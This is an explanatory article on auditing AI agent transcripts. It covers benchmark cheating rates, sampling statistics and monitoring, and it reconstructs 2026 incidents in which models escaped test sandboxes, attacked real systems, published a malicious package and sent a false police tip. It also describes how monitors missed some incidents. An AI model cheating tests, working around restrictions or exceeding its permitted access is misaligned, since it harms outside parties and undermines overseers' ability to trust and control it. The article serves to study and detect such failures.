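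In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), Luo, Luu and colleagues audited 3,810 passing transcripts from five benchmarks. They confirmed a violation only if the transcript showed how the agent got around the task, that it did so knowingly, and that doing so affected the grade or was meant to. The table gives the share of passed SWE-Bench Pro tasks with at least one such violation.

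| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment, because network access and other settings differed between the runs. Fable 5.1 passed 36 of the tasks in the comparison and Fable 5 passed 49, but the transcripts show that Fable 5 cheated on 12 of the 13 extra tasks. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the newer model was worse at coding.

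Repairing the test also required new transcripts. On one task, the researchers blocked the route an agent had used to reach the hidden material, and replaying the agent's commands no longer worked. They then ran seven new attempts, and in one of them an agent found a second copy of the material elsewhere in the environment.

Reading transcripts can also clear a model. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) reports that the developers of a smaller model for office work audited 4,352 transcripts and confirmed cheating in four, all of them attempts at the same task. This suggests a defect in that task more than a habit of the model.

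### How to count a cheated run

Reviewers who agree that an agent cheated still have to decide what to do with the run. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to estimate a "50% time horizon" for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time.

| Runs with cheating count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
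|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR's standard method counts these runs as failures, but METR considers none of the three results robust. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

Some people would count looked-up fixes as successes because finding an answer is also a skill. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. Looking up a published fix is sensible at work, but it won't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

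### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks found errors that could make scores too high or too low. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. It had examined 27.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected working solutions. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

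SWE-Bench Pro has similar problems. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. In one task, the prompt asked for text with one leading space but the hidden tests required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. Other tasks had tests that checked too little, so incomplete work could pass.

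An automatic filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents then examined these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each of the 286 and judged 249 to be broken. The two reviews differed most on tests that checked too little, which were marked as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark by the engineers and 4.1% in the agents' review. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any faults there are missing from both totals.

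### A procedure for reading transcripts

Kirgis and colleagues offer four principles: decide what the analysis should establish, confirm that the logs contain the necessary information, check the labels against people's judgements, and measure how the labels relate to passes and failures. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed instructions, based on practice at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), its American counterpart CAISI, METR and others.

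Suppose the shop tests its refund agent on 1,000 simulated conversations before release. A run passes if the order the customer complained about ends up refunded, and 900 runs pass. This check would pass a run in which the agent also refunded two other orders.

The shop should write down its questions before anyone reads a transcript, for example "Did the agent refund an order that the customer hadn't asked about?" It should also decide beforehand whether such a run counts as a failure, since METR's results show that this choice can matter a lot. Then it should check that the logs contain the information needed to answer each question, such as the agent's full instructions.

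Next, someone reads a random sample of transcripts. If a pattern occurs in 5% of runs, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including it at least once. Dubois and colleagues also suggest reading suspiciously short successes, runs that nearly hit a limit, and cases where an agent solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. The shop should leave these selected runs out when it estimates how common a problem is.

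The reader turns their notes into a codebook, or rubric, which defines each label and gives examples of what does and doesn't count. Dubois and colleagues show why this is hard. Models sometimes refused to work on a cybersecurity test, and a search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many of the refusals, so they defined four categories, from no refusal to a persistent refusal to attempt the task. They later extended the definition of an indirect refusal to cover agents that gave up and claimed the task was impossible.

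A codebook can also use a scale. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) describes an audit of 1,300 long coding runs in which a model gave each run a suspicion score. Honest work scored about 0, a first step towards an exploit about 0.3, and a deliberate bypass in the finished work at least 0.85. Scales need care because models tend to repeat the same few values.

A model then applies the codebook to the remaining transcripts. It should cite the message that supports each label so that a person can check it quickly. CAISI found it useful to start with reviewer models that flagged too much, because people could discard false alarms but would miss any case that no model had flagged. The reviewer models also became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution and the run's result. Cursor hid the result from its auditor, which prevents a pass from biasing its judgement. The shop could try both approaches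 on a few dozen transcripts and keep whichever agrees more often with human reviewers.

People then label some of the same transcripts, ideally without seeing the model's answers. They have to include runs the model did not flag. Say the model flags 60 of the shop's 900 passes, and staff confirm 45 of them. Staff also read a random 100 of the other 840 and find 2 the model missed, which suggests about 17 misses in total.

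- Precision, the share of flagged runs that really had the problem, is 45/60, or 75%.
- Recall, which is the capture rate of the model's flags, is about 45/62, or 73%.

If the shop counts these 62 runs as failures, its score falls from 90% to about 84%. Because staff found only two misses, the real number of misses could plausibly be from 2 to 59, putting the score between 80% and 85%. Problems that occur in only a few runs per million need a different calculation, because false alarms can far outnumber real cases.

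The last step is to compare the labels with the results. In 2025, CAISI searched its own test logs and found that every model it examined on one cybersecurity benchmark had tried to guess an answer, but no guess had worked. Those attempts may be useful evidence about the models' behaviour, but they did not inflate the scores. Successful cheating was rarer. On a coding benchmark of 498 tasks, the worst case was a model that passed five by writing code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug.

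If a behaviour appears in both passing and failing runs, reviewers can calculate a risk ratio. When agents pass 60% of runs with the behaviour and 40% of runs without it, the ratio is 1.5. The behaviour may not cause the higher pass rate, because it may be more common on easy tasks.

### Reporting agreement

The share of labels on which two reviewers agree can look impressive when nearly all the cases are alike. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each reviewer uses each label, then

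> κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Two of the researchers in the Luo and colleagues audit labelled 39 transcripts independently. They agreed on 34 about whether the agent had earned its pass, or 87%, but kappa was only 0.25. All five disagreements went the same way, with one reviewer harsher than the other. Only one set of counts fits these figures:

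| | Milder reviewer: unearned | Milder reviewer: legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher reviewer: unearned | 33 | 5 |
| Harsher reviewer: legitimate | 0 | 1 |

Chance alone would produce agreement of about 83%, so 87% is a small improvement. The low kappa doesn't show that the reviewers were careless, because the sample contained too few honest passes to test whether they could recognise one. The automated labels have the same problem. They matched the researchers' labels on all 31 transcripts where the researchers agreed using three categories, but at most one of those was a legitimate pass. This is good evidence that the system recognises cheating, but it barely tests whether the system clears honest work.

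The airline study is a more balanced test because people judged exactly half of the tasks faulty. This table compares other reviewers' labels with the researchers' manual labels. The kappas are calculated from the published counts.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged, of 50 | Precision | Recall | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team at Amazon | 24 | 83% | 80% | 82% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% | 72% | 0.44 |
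| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% | 80% | 0.60 |

GPT-5 missed only two faulty tasks but flagged 12 sound ones, so it would have been useful for choosing which tasks people should read, but not which to delete. The models' agreement with the researchers may be slightly inflated, because the researchers checked the tasks manually after the models had produced a first set of labels. The Amazon comparison doesn't have this problem, because Kirgis and colleagues discovered the other team's work only after finishing their own.

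High agreement can also come from a narrow test. In the refusal example, Dubois and colleagues report 99% accuracy across the four categories, but only one researcher supplied the correct labels. They then refined the definition and checked the new results against the same transcripts. A stricter check would use a second person and transcripts that were not used to write the codebook.

A published audit should give the number of transcripts people read, how they chose them, the full table of agreements and disagreements, and the name of the labelling model. A new labelling model needs a new check, even with the same codebook.

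### Tools

CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes Inspect Scout, an open-source program that AISI built with Meridian Labs for this kind of work. It can search transcripts for keywords, have a model label them, and compare the model's labels with people's. It works well with logs from Inspect AI, AISI's open-source program for running tests. Kirgis and colleagues used Docent, a tool from Transluce, for the airline study. RAND's Judge Reliability Harness can generate artificial examples when a category is too rare to check with real ones.

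These tools don't all use the same log format, so a developer should check that its logs load before running a large test. Beginners can practise on public transcripts, which several coding leaderboards now release with their scores.

### Cost, disagreement and bias

The most practical objection is that having a strong model read very long transcripts several times costs money that could pay for more test runs. Kirgis and colleagues answer that reading is cheaper than running, because the agent has to process its growing history at every step. In the earlier example of a run with 100 model calls, one reading would take about 2% as much input as the run did (100,000 tokens against 5 million), though the saving in money is smaller if the provider discounts repeated text. People's time is harder to save. OpenAI's engineers made at least 1,430 separate reviews, five for each flagged task.

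Reviewers also disagree, and using a model to judge another model can bring back the faults of automatic scoring. But disagreement is often informative. CAISI found unclear rules in the codebook by looking at cases where its reviewer models disagreed. Where people still disagree after the rules are clear, the auditor can publish a range. OpenAI's two reviews put the share of broken tasks at 27% and 34%, and either is high enough to make the benchmark unreliable. In the airline study, the four sets of labels gave totals of 24 to 35 faulty tasks, so about half or more were faulty whichever set one accepts.

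The objection I would not expect better software to remove is that reviewers tend to find what they look for.

Someone who reads 1,000 transcripts looking for cheating will find many ambiguous actions and may start to see all of them as suspicious. Luo and colleagues guarded against this by treating every pass as legitimate unless there was evidence against it. A second model then generated arguments against the first model's verdict, and a third step settled disagreements, which changed 7.9% of the cases. Cursor's rerun was a tougher check, because if the auditor had been wrong about the copying, blocking access to the answers should have made little difference to the score.

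The choice of transcripts can introduce the same bias. Luo and colleagues examined only passes, so their audit could only lower a score. The search for faulty airline tasks could only raise a score, because its rules applied only to failed runs. The shop should draw random transcripts from both its 900 passes and its 100 failures, and give reviewers the same questions for each.

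## Searching the logs of a system in service for unreported failures

Tests before release check the refund agent's runs against an answer key, though the key may contain errors. Once the agent is dealing with real customers, nothing marks a run as passed or failed, and customers report only the failures they notice and care about. The shop has to search its logs for the rest, and it has to do so on a schedule because no complaint will prompt a search.

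### An audit routine

Every month, someone at the shop should read a random sample of transcripts, most of which will show runs that went well. Reading 250 transcripts a month at three minutes each takes about 12 hours and covers 3,000 runs a year. The reader answers the same written questions about every run, using the codebook from the tests before release. The sample is meant to show how often the agent fails, so the reader shouldn't swap a dull transcript for a more interesting one.

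The shop should also search all its stored runs for particular faults. Ordinary software can do some of this, for example by listing every refund on an order number that the customer never mentioned. A model can look for faults that can't be found without reading the conversation, such as an answer that contradicts the returns policy.

Faults already found in other systems are good things to search for. In October 2026, Anthropic published a list of unintended actions by its models, which included submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching data that was supposed to require a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic described most of these as "persistence", meaning that the model could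 not complete a task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. The shop could therefore search for runs in which one tool call failed and the agent then got the same result another way. This search would find the store credit that the agent issued through the managers' tool while the refund tool was down.

The shop has to start both the reading and the searching again whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the tools, because a thousand clean transcripts from the old version are weak evidence about the new one. It should read a few hundred transcripts from the first days after the change rather than wait for the next monthly sample. It can also give the new version old customer messages, with the refund tool disconnected, and compare its decisions with the old version's. Sometimes the provider updates a model without the shop changing anything, so someone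 should watch the log field that shows which model answered.

All of this has to happen before the transcripts are deleted. If the shop deletes most of them after 90 days, a monthly search can check each run about three times. A yearly search would miss most of the transcripts from the first nine months of the year.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the reader finds no failures in 3,000 random transcripts. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of drawing 3,000 clean transcripts is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, and the 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

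> (1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%

If the failure rate were any higher, the reader would have had more than a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is about 3 divided by the sample size when the reader finds no failures. The bound would be about 0.16% if the reader had found one failure and 0.21% if they had found two.

A failure rate of 0.1% would still mean 100 failures a year for the shop, and 10,000 for a service with 10 million conversations a year. Finding no failures in 3,000 transcripts is therefore much less reassuring when a large company reports it.

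The bound also assumes that the reader recognises every failure. If the reader notices only half of them, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. The bound applies to the average across all runs, so the rate in a small group could be much higher. If 2% of customers write in Polish, about 60 of the 3,000 transcripts will be in Polish, and the bound for those customers is 3/60, or 5%.

Reading a few hundred transcripts after an update will reveal a very large rise in failures, but it can't show that the new version is slightly worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.5% to 0.75%, the shop would have to read nearly 16,000 transcripts from before the update and as many from after it.

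### Scanning for rare failures

Reading transcripts at random is a poor way to find very rare failures. Suppose a large service has 10 million transcripts, and in 100 of them the agent revealed a stranger's address. A random sample of 3,000 would have about a 97% chance of including none of the 100. An auditor would have to read about 300,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

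The service therefore has a model scan every transcript. The model flags 90% of the real failures (its sensitivity, or recall) and 1% of the harmless transcripts.

| | Real failures | Harmless transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| In the archive | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | 99,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,899,901 |

The scan wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts, and there are 100,000 harmless transcripts for every failure, so only about one flagged transcript in 1,100 contains a real failure. Checking every flagged transcript at two minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of one person's work.

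A more sensitive scan would hardly help, since there are only ten more failures to find. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would reduce the number of flagged transcripts to about 1,100. The usual way to do this is to have a second, more careful model review the transcripts the first one flagged. If the second model has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first model's, it will leave 81 real failures and about 1,000 false alarms, which a person can check in a week. But if both models misread the same kinds of passage, the second will let through many of the first one's false alarms.

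Human reviewers at the last stage make mistakes too. A reviewer who dismissed every flag in the table without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time, and doing so is probably tempting after a few hundred false alarms. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. The service could also add a few known failures to the flagged cases to test whether reviewers still catch them.

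Known failures are also the best way to check the scan's 90% sensitivity. Sampling the transcripts the scan cleared won't work, because only 10 of the 9.9 million contain a failure. If the service plants 50 known failures in the archive and the scan flags 45, the scan's sensitivity to that kind of failure is probably between 78% and 97%. The test reveals little about kinds of failure nobody has seen yet.

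### Estimating how many failures nobody found

Two incomplete lists of failures can give an estimate of the total. Suppose customers report 60 failures in a year, a log search finds 100, and 20 are on both lists. The search found 20 of the 60 failures that customers reported, which is a third. If it also found a third of all failures, its 100 imply a total of 300:

> total ≈ (60 × 100) / 20 = 300

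Ecologists call this method capture–recapture and use it to count animals. Here the two lists contain 140 different failures, so about 160 remain unfound. Customers reported 60 of the estimated 300 failures, a capture rate of 20%. The estimate of 300 could be off by roughly 90 in either direction through chance alone.

The method assumes that a failure on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second list. This is often false, because obvious failures are easier for everyone to find. Imagine that the agent really made 720 mistakes:

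- 120 were obvious, such as a refund of the wrong amount. Customers reported half of these and the search found a third.
- 600 were quiet, such as a believable wrong answer about the returns policy. Customers reported none of these and the search found a tenth.

Customers then report 60 failures, the search finds 40 + 60 = 100, and 20 are on both lists. The formula still gives 300, which is less than half the true total, and no one could detect the error from these three numbers alone.

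The estimate can also be too high. If customers mostly complain about slow refunds and the search is mostly for wrong amounts, few failures will be on both lists, however many there are in total. With an overlap of 5, the formula gives 1,200. Poor record-keeping also inflates the estimate, because staff may not realise that a complaint and a transcript concern the same failure. When nothing is on both lists, as in the hospital study by Classen and colleagues, the formula divides by zero.

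The shop can reasonably treat the 300 as a minimum if both methods are more likely to find obvious failures and staff have matched the lists carefully. If a random sample suggests a much higher total, the shop should rely on the sample, because it doesn't depend on how the two lists overlap.

### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched a huge archive of transcripts for a handful of bad runs. The transcripts came from testing and training, not a public service, but the company faced the same difficulty because no outsider had complained.

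On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests two days later, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It went through 141,006 runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found the three break-ins, spread over six runs. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it contacted successfully had not noticed anything.

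Until then, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most tests it had run automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. A random 10% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had a 53% chance of missing all six runs from the three incidents, and only about a 0.3% chance of including at least one run from each incident.

The July search also missed an incident. Anthropic had relied on an "agentic search", in which an AI agent looks for the relevant material, because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while assembling records for METR's independent review. Anthropic then scanned it and found a fourth incident, from January.

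The search missed the fourth incident because it covered only runs where Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, so a better reviewer would have missed it too. The incidents happened because people were wrong about which test environments had internet access, which made their beliefs a poor guide to which runs to read.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and the logs of subagents (agents started by another agent). This time it first checked the transcripts themselves for evidence of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

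The second search was much stronger than the first because it depended less on what people believed about the tests. But finding all four known incidents is a weak check on its sensitivity. A search that misses half of all such incidents would pass that check about 6% of the time. The second search's designers also already knew what the four incidents looked like. In addition, a run whose transcript contained no sign of internet access would never have reached the second stage.

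Claude's review had to be very selective as well. The four incidents took place in seven runs, so about one in 1.3 million of the flagged transcripts contained an incident. If the review had raised false alarms on 1% of the flagged transcripts, people would have had to read 92,000 of them.

The cost of searching transcripts depends mostly on how many there are. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls Anthropic's search one on a scale that almost no other developer could run, and a detailed account of "how expensive knowing is". That is true for an archive of that size, but the shop has about one transcript for every 4,800 that Anthropic searched, so it could have a model read them all without a cheap first pass. It also couldn't copy Anthropic's first pass if its agent used the web for ordinary work, because nearly every transcript would contain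 a web address.

### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic also used the transcripts of the first three incidents to test whether its monitors would have caught them. Each incident involved a different model: Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and an internal research model.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, which stop customers from using Claude for hacking | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |
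| Auto mode, which checks a coding agent's actions before they run | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% of actions | Denied 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the incident, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

After the incidents, Anthropic had also built new monitors to detect models that probe or escape a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. The monitors block the action, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic reports that they catch this behaviour reliably.

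The cyber classifiers would have been useless in these tests, despite their excellent results in the table. They flagged all three runs within the first 7,000 tokens, before the models had done anything wrong, probably because the instructions asked for a cyberattack. They would presumably stop legitimate runs too. Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests because they flag so much. A test on transcripts of known incidents measures only sensitivity, so a monitor that flags everything gets a perfect score.

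Auto mode's 7% denial rate would probably have been more useful to an auditor than to someone trying to prevent harm. The internal model took well over a thousand actions, so auto mode would have denied dozens of them, and an auditor who saw those denials in a log would probably have opened the transcript. But most of the harmful actions would have gone through, and Anthropic concludes that auto mode may not have reliably prevented the harm. Anthropic suggests that the run looked unusually like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode was instructed to allow.

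The offline monitor, a model with written instructions followed by a filter, is closest to what the shop would use in an audit. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worried Anthropic most, because it accepted the monitored model's claims that the internet was a simulation. When Anthropic showed it only the messages, tool calls and results, without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions instead of 1%.

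Monitors sometimes need to read reasoning traces to catch a failure, as the incident with the internal research model shows. The monitor flagged nothing in that run's messages, tool calls or results, perhaps because they did not make the harm clear. It caught the incident only because the model's reasoning described the harm. An auditor should therefore run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and review any run that either pass flags. This will produce more false alarms, but each pass alone would have missed one of the three incidents.

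Someone testing a monitor should also try it on transcripts where the agent argues convincingly that a bad action is fine. For example, a reviewer that accepted the refund agent's reading of "affected" in run 5521 would have cleared two wrong refunds.

### The visa applications and the police tip

Anthropic disclosed the false police tip and the visa applications a month after publishing the results of its wider search. The September search may not have covered those runs, or Anthropic may have passed over them as minor. The incidents went unnoticed for weeks or months.

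*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) gives the dates of the visa applications, based on a State Department official's account. Bot Mutiny collects dates for the police tip from the police, Anthropic and other news outlets.

| | Visa applications | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| The model submitted the form | 1 in May, 19 in August | 18 July, 11:27 p.m. |
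| Anthropic discovered it | Late September | 28 September |
| Anthropic told the agency | 8 October | 7 or 8 October |
| Detection delay | About four to five months for the first, three weeks to two months for the rest | 72 days |
| Time from discovery to notice | At least 8 days | 9 or 10 days |

CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the police heard on 7 October, but a note in Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October, "as soon as our technical review was complete".

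The police tip would have been hard to find by searching for broken rules. Anthropic had asked the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Anthropic told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model reached a page about an unsolved homicide and used the tip form to report having seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, so no detective received it.

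A broader search would have found it. An auditor could list every run in which an agent sent something to an outside website, whether or not the instructions allowed it, and sort the list by recipient. A message to a police department would stand out. The shop can do the same with every action its agent takes outside the shop's own systems.

If Anthropic had discovered the May visa application by the end of July, it could have fixed the test before the model filed the other 19.

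A regular search puts a rough limit on such delays. If the shop searches every T days, and each search has an independent chance *s* of catching a given failure, the average delay is

> T × (1/s − 1/2)

If a monthly search catches 90% of failures, the average failure is found about 18 days after it happens. With a quarterly search, the average is about 55 days. These averages assume that each search has an independent chance of catching a failure, but a search that missed one in June will probably miss it again in July unless someone has improved the search. When the shop improves a search, it should run the new version on all the transcripts it still has, not just the latest month's.

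Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also built tools that blocked every disclosed case in its trials, although it already knew about these cases too.

The White House responded to the disclosures by demanding that AI companies report incidents immediately, and its AI task force warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". Curi and colleagues note that the statement specified no penalties. Immediate notice would have shortened the Philadelphia police's wait of nearly 12 weeks by only 9 or 10 days, because Anthropic was unaware of the tip for the other 72 days. Reporting duties begin only when a company knows about an incident, as The Next Web points out, so a company that never searches its logs could comply with the demand without reporting anything.

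## Reconstructing an incident from its transcripts

Searching the logs produces a list of bad runs. An investigator then has to work out why each one happened, because the right fix depends on the cause. After run 5521, the shop could reword its refund policy, restrict the refund tool or change the model, but only some of these changes would prevent another wrong refund.

### Three kinds of cause

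Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an agent's failure into three kinds. They borrow a method from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from the crew's mistake through working conditions and supervision to the organisation.

- **System factors** are the same every time anyone uses the agent. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffold. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, did the damage in combination.
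- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular use: how the user worded the task, which tools worked, and what information the agent found. A support agent may give vague advice because a limit on requests has cut it off from the customer's order history.
- **Cognitive errors** are mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. They come closest to the harm, but the other two kinds of factor produce them.

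In run 5521, the loose policy wording and a refund tool that accepted any order number were both contextual factors. Reading "affected" as "all four orders" was a cognitive error.

Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have the activity log, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. A transcript is often enough to find a cognitive error and the context that led to it. System factors are harder to test from one transcript because they were also present in runs that went well. An investigator needs other runs for comparison, or access to the model to try the same situation again.

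The categories can overlap. For example, a badly designed training reward is part of the system but also encodes the task. Ezell and colleagues suggest filing such a cause under whichever category best helps someone find a fix.

### The break-in that the first search missed

The fourth of Anthropic's break-ins, which its July search missed, had causes of all three kinds. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was taking a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to retrieve a secret piece of text, the flag, from a target machine. According to Anthropic, the model accidentally cut off its target, which made the exercise impossible. It recognised this and tried to end the task, but the command failed. It tried to give up seven more times over the rest of the run. It also found a way onto the real internet, entered an outside party's machine, collected passwords and read one person's personal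 information.

The run ended when the model reached its text limit. A shutdown record would have contained only that reason.

| Possible cause | Kind | Evidence that tests it | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command for giving up did not work | System (scaffold) | Failed attempts in the transcript, and the scaffold's configuration | Confirmed |
| The test environment had a route to the internet | Contextual (tools) | Network settings | Confirmed |
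| The instructions did not list the permitted targets | Contextual (task) | The prompt | Confirmed |
| The model misjudged whose machine it had entered | Cognitive (understanding) | Reasoning trace | 87% of passages treated the attacks as part of the exercise, and 1% raised the possibility of an unrelated victim |
| The model did not ask whether it had permission | Cognitive (decision) | Reasoning trace | No passage raised the question |
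| Training had made the model careless | System (learning) | Training records and other runs | Anthropic has not studied this in depth for this model |

The broken command was probably the easiest of these to fix. Anthropic later re-ran the transcript of a different model that had also lost its target, adding an instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty. The model gave up within four turns every time. An investigator who read only the reasoning trace of the Opus 4.6 run would have correctly seen that the model was careless, but could have missed that it had been trying to stop.

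### Anthropic's two explanations

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic said the other three break-ins were closer to operational failures than to model failures. A misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, and the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation. The evidence was in the reasoning traces, where the models repeatedly called the internet simulated.

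In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation. It wrote that it should have avoided strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the break-ins to two faults in the models themselves. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm.

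Fixing the network would have been enough if the models had only been misinformed. But if they were biased and reckless, they might do similar damage the next time containment fails, so Anthropic also has to change how it trains and tests them.

Anthropic reached the new explanation by applying four methods to the same transcripts.

### Reading the run closely

In the most worrying run, Claude Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions, most of them to try to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. At action 81, the model wrote that the site's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an unacceptable attack on the real world. It then concluded that the internet was probably simulated, and later published the package.

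A reader in a hurry could take action 82 as proof of an honest mistake. Anthropic therefore checked how the model had treated the evidence throughout the run. The reasoning described 72% of the tool results as part of the simulation, left the question aside for 27%, and clearly recognised 1% as signs of the real internet. (That 1% was three cases, so the percentages presumably cover around 300 actions and not the whole run.)

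Next, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same tool results one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but something during the original run kept it from doing so. Part of the gap is reasonable, because the instructions had told the original model that it had no internet access, and the fresh copies didn't see that statement. But a careful agent would have begun to doubt the instructions as contrary evidence accumulated, and Mythos 5 never ran a systematic test.

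An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, did run tests. It deliberated for roughly 50,000 tokens and decided that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. Over that span it judged 31% of the evidence to be real and 38% to be simulated, while a fresh copy judged 66% of it to be real, so this model was also biased, though less so.

In the third case, a close reading of the transcript was enough to rule out the July explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 had found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Its reasoning described the website as real and the 433 people listed there as real users. The model attacked anyway, on the assumption that a site it could reach from the exercise must be part of the exercise.

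### Questioning the model afterwards

An investigator can cut a transcript off at any step, add a question from a person, and see how the model answers. Anthropic did this at many points in the Mythos 5 run, asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in about 88% of its answers. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, even though the later evidence pointed more strongly to a real network.

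The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. When Anthropic presented the question as a private note that operators would not see, the share of answers acknowledging harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. In one exchange, the model first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2% when challenged.

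Opus 4.7 gave more useful answers. It agreed 89% of the time that the company was real, and claimed 75% of the time to have permission. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that nobody had, so one question was enough to show that its error was about authorisation.

Such answers are weak evidence of what a model "thought" during the original run, because asking the question changes the situation. Anthropic found that models often replied differently to a general question ("What's going on?") than to a pointed one ("Are you connected to the real internet?").

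### Re-running from a chosen step

In the most informative experiments, Anthropic took a transcript up to a chosen step, changed the evidence in it, let the model continue from there many times, and counted how often it took each action. These experiments didn't rely on the models' descriptions of themselves.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic went back to the moment before the model committed to the malicious package and added signs that the network was real. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the model had been acting this way because it believed the network was simulated, weakening that belief should have made these actions less common. Only a flat statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from using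 its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of continuations.

A second experiment tested whether the model kept going because of what it had already done. Anthropic inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task.

| Turns between the reminder and the next action | Continuations in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
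| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

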